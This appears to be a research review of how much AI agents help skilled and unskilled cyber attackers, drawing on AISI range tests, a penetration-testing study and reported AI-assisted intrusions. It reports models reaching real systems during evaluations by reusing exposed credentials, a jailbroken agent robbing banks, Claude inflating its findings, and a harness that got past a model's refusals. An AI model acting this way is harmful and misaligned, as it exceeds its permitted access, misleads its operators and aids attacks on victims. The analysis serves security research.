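The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the agent has to complete many steps that depend on earlier ones. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges. One, called The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a company network, and the other involves a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

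AISI also found that raising each run's token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. This required "no specific technical sophistication from the operator", who only had to pay for a longer run. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps at the lower limit and about 16 at the higher one. A novice can therefore make up for some missing skill by spending more, but a well-funded expert can buy the same improvement.

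This replacement takes many tokens, because each tenfold increase added roughly the same number of steps. At that rate, Opus 4.6 would have needed several hundred times as many tokens again to finish the range. Better models closed that gap sooner. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the steps would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version completed them in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. According to TechInformed, the International AI Safety Report 2026 had concluded earlier that year that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people.

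If an agent succeeds 30% of the time, an operator who runs it three times has a 66% chance of at least one success, and rerunning it takes no skill. But in these ranges a failed attempt costs only money, because nobody is watching for the attacker.

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, is more like a well-run company's network than the earlier ranges, which contained a weak route for the agent to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls and no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

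Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, which is still high enough for a novice to rely on. AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's rating of the models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify for that rating by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal, which is about the least an operator can contribute.

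Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several limits of the test. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would, though without a password. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in. Some news coverage contrasted the fastest run, at just over five hours, with the five months AISI spent building the range, but that doesn't compare the models with human attackers. The test indicates how much a novice could gain from the agent, but without a human success rate, it doesn't show how much an expert could gain.

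AISI also switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse many hacking requests. OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to bypass those safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Thesis9, OpenAI reserves a more permissive version for approved security users. If the vetting works, professionals will have a stronger agent than most novices. Experts could then gain more because of this access, even if they direct the agent no better than anyone else would.

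### ARTEMIS and ten professionals

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) had ten security professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in everyday use. Each professional had up to ten hours of active work. The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, which divides the work among many AI helpers and tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. Scores reflected the severity and technical difficulty of each valid finding.

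| Agent | Model | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Professionals outscored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | Mix of models | 11 | 9 | 9 of 10 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 5 of 10 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 2 of 10 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | None |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | None |

Anyone able to start the better version of ARTEMIS would have beaten nine professionals. The model fees were affordable, at about $59 an hour for that version and $18 for the GPT-5 version. The professionals were much better at recognizing real findings, though, with 2 false submissions out of 71, compared with 7 out of 22 for ARTEMIS. In one case, ARTEMIS reported a successful login when the system had sent it back to the login page, a mistake that a person looking at the screen would be unlikely to make.

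ARTEMIS also had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a web page, while ARTEMIS reported minor faults in the same page and moved on. But working without a browser helped both versions of ARTEMIS break into an old server that the professionals had abandoned because their browsers would not load its page.

The researchers then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses that people had found but it had missed. It found each of them at least once. With the most detailed hints it found at least three of the four, but when the researchers told it only which machine to examine, it found at most one. The agent could evidently carry out attacks that it hadn't tried on its own. This is the best evidence from these tests that an expert could improve an agent's results, since a novice wouldn't know what to suggest.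 The test probably exaggerates the benefit, because the researchers already knew the answers and a real expert would have to guess. The researchers also made only one attempt at each level of detail.

Results depended heavily on the software used to run the model. GPT-5 outscored five professionals when run in ARTEMIS but none when run in CyAgent. Claude Code refused the task and found nothing, while ARTEMIS ran on the same underlying model without refusals. Building ARTEMIS took security and AI expertise, but Lin and colleagues published the code, so others can use it without that expertise.

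On Cybench, a collection of CTF challenges, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. Skill in setting up an agent may therefore matter more in a large, untidy network than in a short exercise with a single target. If so, RAND's challenges would be poorly suited to measuring the effect of that skill.

These models date from 2025, and current ones may no longer make the same mistakes. Ten professionals are also too few for a reliable ranking, and they had less time than the week or two a penetration test usually takes.

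### Where expertise may still matter

Agents' tendency to repeat themselves is one reason to doubt that novices can match experts. SC World describes a comparison in which an agent made about 500 tool calls over an hour without finding a weakness, while a human analyst changed approach and gained full access in about five minutes. The researchers concluded that human direction combined with AI execution works best, but this may already be out of date for the strongest models. On Zero Energy, AISI saw both Astra models form hypotheses, test them and build their own tools, which is much closer to what the analyst did.

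False results are a more persistent problem. Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* covers research by the security company Forescout, which found that some public models could find and exploit weaknesses without elaborate prompting, but that false positives remained common. A novice can rule out many of these by trying them, unless an alert defender is watching.

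None of these tests included such a defender. Agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms in the earlier AISI ranges, and Zero Energy had automated controls but no security team responding to them. At the university, the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. An expert might be better than a novice at helping an agent avoid detection, but the researchers didn't test that. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, but warn that the results will then depend on the defenders' skill. Defenders may also have AI, which tests of attack alone don't measure.

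The researchers also chose the targets, so no novice or agent had to decide which organisation was worth attacking. The closest test was ARTEMIS's search among 8,000 machines, and its results when given hints suggest that knowing where to look was a large part of the difficulty.

Getting into a network may be harder than moving around inside it. The Last Ones begins after the attacker has gained access, and the setup error gave the models on Zero Energy a similar start. In a consultancy's test of 18 models, reported in The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, Claude Mythos took administrator control every time it started with a stolen employee credential. It was also the only model that could break in from outside without one. An operator using any of the other 17 would have had to obtain a credential first.

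Agents also do less well on some real software than on AISI's ranges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A novice who relied on it would have failed more than 60% of them. An expert using it could have done better, but Irregular's figures are for the model and don't show how much better.

RAND goes beyond its own test when it says it is reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems now or very soon. Some accidents support that assumption. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Nobody had picked those systems as suitable targets or prepared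 them for a test. But we hear about incidents like these because the agent got in, so we can't use them to estimate how often one would fail.

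## Reported attacks by skilled and unskilled operators using AI

Reported attacks include conditions that the tests leave out, because real attackers choose their own targets and some of those targets have people defending them. AI developers, cloud providers and governments have published cases involving both skilled and unskilled operators. A well-documented case can show what a certain kind of operator can achieve with AI, but not how much of the result was uplift, because nobody knows what the same person would have done without AI.

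### A ransomware seller with little technical skill

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a person in Britain who used Claude to create ransomware, software that locks victims' files until they pay. The person had advertised it on criminal forums since at least January 2025, for $400 to $1,200. They decided what the ransomware should do and kept asking for improvements, while Claude supplied the parts that needed expertise, such as the encryption.

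Anthropic judged that the seller "does not appear capable" of writing those parts, or fixing problems in them, without AI. That caution is appropriate, because how the seller used Claude is good evidence of what they asked for but weaker evidence of what they could have done alone.

Anthropic considered the ransomware capable, but its report doesn't identify a victim. The case therefore shows that someone with apparently little skill can produce ransomware and put it on sale, but not that they could break into a company, which the customers have to do themselves.

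### A state-linked espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes much more skilled operators. In September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. It called the group well-resourced and professionally coordinated, partly because the group ran several intrusions at once. The group had also built software that divided each attack into small tasks and passed them to many copies of Claude.

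Anthropic estimates from the speed and volume of requests that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from research to attack and choosing which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours working on getting into a system, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

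These figures measure effort, so we can't use them to judge how much the people mattered. A few minutes of good judgement may decide whether hours of work succeed. Someone also had to build the software beforehand.

Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude often exaggerated its findings, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. A novice could check a password by trying it, but recognising that a supposedly secret document is already public takes more knowledge of the target.

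Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups may now be able to carry out attacks like this one. This was a prediction, because the group Anthropic observed was experienced.

### An attacker who moved on from hard targets

Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) provides the best evidence of where an unskilled operator gets stuck. It describes a Russian-speaking person or small group who got into more than 600 FortiGate devices, which protect company networks, in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks, write tools and suggest commands, so the AI seems to have worked mostly as an assistant.

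AWS rated the attacker's own technical ability as low to medium. It had unusually direct evidence, because the attacker had left plans, code and working notes on a publicly accessible server. The notes record repeated failures against systems that were up to date or didn't have the expected weakness. According to AWS, the AI's commands were accurate, but the attacker couldn't adapt when conditions differed from the plan or work out why an attempt had failed.

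The attacker still took over the central account systems of several organisations, but gave up on well-defended targets and looked for easier ones. This resembles RAND's trial, in which chatbots helped novices most with the first steps of an attack, except that trial participants can't abandon a difficult target.

AWS says a campaign this large would once have needed a bigger and more skilled team. That is plausible for the custom tools, which would normally suggest a team of developers. It is less convincing for the break-ins to the 600 devices, because the attacker used weak passwords, and criminals automated password guessing long before they had language models. AI may have contributed more to what the attacker did after getting in.

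### Operators who give an agent a goal

By autumn 2026, attackers could download agent frameworks that automated much more of an attack. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) discusses research by the consultancy NorForge on criminals using one of these frameworks, Cairn. Some of their instructions were as simple as "fetch credit cards", and the agent sometimes succeeded. *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking hacker broke into websites belonging to more than 100 companies while a researcher watched.

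Cairn failed against about 90% of its targets. Incident reports rarely include failures, and NorForge could count these only because the criminals had left their control panels open. An attempt cost about $4.17 on average, so each success cost about $50. An attacker with many possible victims can tolerate failing nine times out of ten, although the same failure rate would be a poor result in a trial with one target per participant.

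Sanabria concludes that the operators had almost no technical skill, because they wrote basic instructions and forgot to secure their own panels. But they had equipped Cairn with hacking tools from CTF competitions, which suggests that somebody knew a little about hacking. An expert might also write short instructions if the agent didn't need longer ones.

Operators differ greatly in how much they direct their AI agents. *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a campaign, studied by the security company Check Point, in which the agent framework ARTEX produced over 400,000 messages across 292 targets. The attacker gave no instructions after the initial setup. Faisal's *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* describes a French-speaking operator who typed 1,801 orders in nine days, or about 200 a day. The agent made only about three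 requests to its model for each order. The security firm SOCRadar, which found the operator's server, considered them unskilled, but they may have made up for some of their missing knowledge by persistently telling the agent what they wanted.

In November 2026 Google reported what it believes is the first attack that AI ran with no human involved at any stage. A settings file in the attack system included instructions for where to enter account keys (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The builder may therefore have expected other people to run it. If so, one skilled developer could supply the expertise for many unskilled operators, as earlier toolmakers did for script kiddies.

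Most reported operators still make some decisions. According to a later FBI notice, summarised in ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), people using these frameworks still choose the targets and supervise the work. Anthropic likewise found in its September 2026 report that people usually kept control of choosing targets, reviewing the results and making money from them. It also reported that a person directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions, so greater AI autonomy doesn't necessarily mean greater harm.

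### Judging skill from what attackers leave behind

Investigators used to treat well-made tools and a wide range of methods as signs of an expert. AI can now supply both, and Anthropic says sophistication is no longer a reliable guide to who is behind an operation. This also makes uplift hard to judge, because a novice who got a lot of help from AI and an expert who got only a little may leave similar evidence.

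Dependence on AI isn't a reliable sign of low skill either. Anthropic's 2025 report also describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who, like the ransomware seller, left much of the programming to Claude. Anthropic credited this developer with strong knowledge of how Windows works. It had to infer from other signs which of the two could have done the programming alone.

The same report describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from possibly 17 or more organisations and demand payment. Anthropic cites the case as evidence that AI can provide "instant expertise". But the criminal had given Claude a file of preferred methods, so they may already have known a good deal about hacking, though they could also have asked an AI to write the file.

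Two cases in the September 2026 report also leave it unclear whether the operators were novices. In one, a lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and got into at least 14. Anthropic presents this as an example of AI turning low-level activists into serious threats. However, the activist developed their own tools and a new way into some websites with Claude's help, and the report doesn't establish how much they could have done before. In the other, a group's AI system found more than a dozen possible new software weaknesses in a month. Two of the group's members were undergraduates, but they studied computing, and one had been an intern at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking.

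The internship is better evidence of skill than anything in the attack, because AI had no part in the internship. The failures in the FortiGate attacker's notes are also useful, since they show what happened when the attacker had no more of the AI's plan to follow. Carelessness is a weaker sign of low skill, since one criminal in Anthropic's report ran a large automated system for stealing passwords and keys, yet exposed the address of their own server.

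Guru and colleagues scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. They rated each person's technical skill and gave the account a risk score based on the threat the person posed, how much the AI contributed, and the actual or possible impact. Skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation.

The weak correlation doesn't show that skill makes little difference to uplift. The risk score doesn't measure success, and it includes harm that an account might have caused but didn't. The skill ratings were based on activity that AI had helped with, so they are probably noisy, which would weaken the correlation. The choice of accounts could weaken it further. If unskilled people come to Anthropic's attention mainly by doing something dangerous, while skilled people stand out anyway, the unskilled people in the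 sample will be more dangerous than unskilled users in general.

### Which attackers get noticed

AWS, NorForge and SOCRadar all learned about the operators they describe from servers or panels that those operators had left open. An expert is less likely to make that mistake, so cases found this way will overrepresent novices.

Published cases could greatly overstate novices' share of successful attacks. Suppose 100 novices and 100 experts use AI to attack companies, and 20 novices and 60 experts succeed. Investigators identify half of the successful novices, because novices are careless, but only 5% of the successful experts. They publish ten cases about novices and three about experts. Novices make up 77% of the published cases, although they carried out only 25% of the successful attacks.

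The example also shows why reported cases can't reveal AI's average effect. The 13 reports would describe the same break-ins whether AI had made all of them possible or none. They leave out the 80 novices and 40 experts who failed, so a reader can't work out either group's success rate or how AI changed it.

AI companies' evidence is limited in a different way, because they mainly see people who use their own models. The automated system Google found could also run on models hosted on the attackers' own machines, where no AI company could monitor the requests. Skilled attackers may be better able to set up such models, and so more likely to stay hidden. Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones, so they probably make attackers look more successful than most are.

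### New attackers or faster ones

In a November 2026 alert, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI said that the AI tool ARTEX enables people "with minimal technical expertise" to run complex operations against many targets at once. Some intrusions went from target selection to privileged access in less than three hours. But Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that both states and criminals use ARTEX, so its spread doesn't show which group gained more.

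The number of newcomers is also unclear. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November 2026. About 90% first appeared after the developer withdrew the software. But some belong to researchers, and others may belong to criminals who previously used other tools. The FBI's December notice did not include a number of incidents.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime communities, provides the best evidence that AI mainly helps existing attackers. It found that language models and coding assistants had done relatively little to lower the skill barrier for novices and had mostly made skilled people more capable. It argues that lack of technical skill was never much of an obstacle, because criminals could already get ready-made programs and instructions. This challenges the idea that AI opens cybercrime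 to people who previously lacked the skill for it.

Google's reports from the same period mostly agree. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) described attackers becoming more productive at research, deception and writing malware. By September, the group's chief analyst, John Hultquist, was saying that we can assume all attackers use AI in some way and have benefited from it, as quoted in ITPro's *‘We can assume that all threat actors are using AI’*. If he is right, signs of AI in an attack are no longer much help in judging whether the attacker is a novice.

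The two sides are partly describing different technology. The cybercrime study appeared in March 2026, several months before ARTEX, and looked largely at tools that help people write code. Many of the strongest cases of unskilled operators breaking into companies date from later in the year and involve agents. Guru and colleagues had already seen more low- and mid-skilled people using AI during live attacks in the second half of their study, which ended in March. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase in high-risk activity.

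The later cases are good evidence that unskilled people can now succeed with agents, but much weaker evidence that AI brought those people into crime, because unskilled attackers aren't necessarily new. The FortiGate attacker, for example, might have spent years using other people's programs against similar weakly protected systems. To count newcomers, investigators would need to know what operators were doing before they had AI, perhaps from old forum accounts or criminal records.

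Existing attackers can also reach new victims, even if no newcomers join them. Anthropic argues that agents make it worthwhile to attack less rewarding targets, which would weaken the protection that Irregular calls attacker scarcity.
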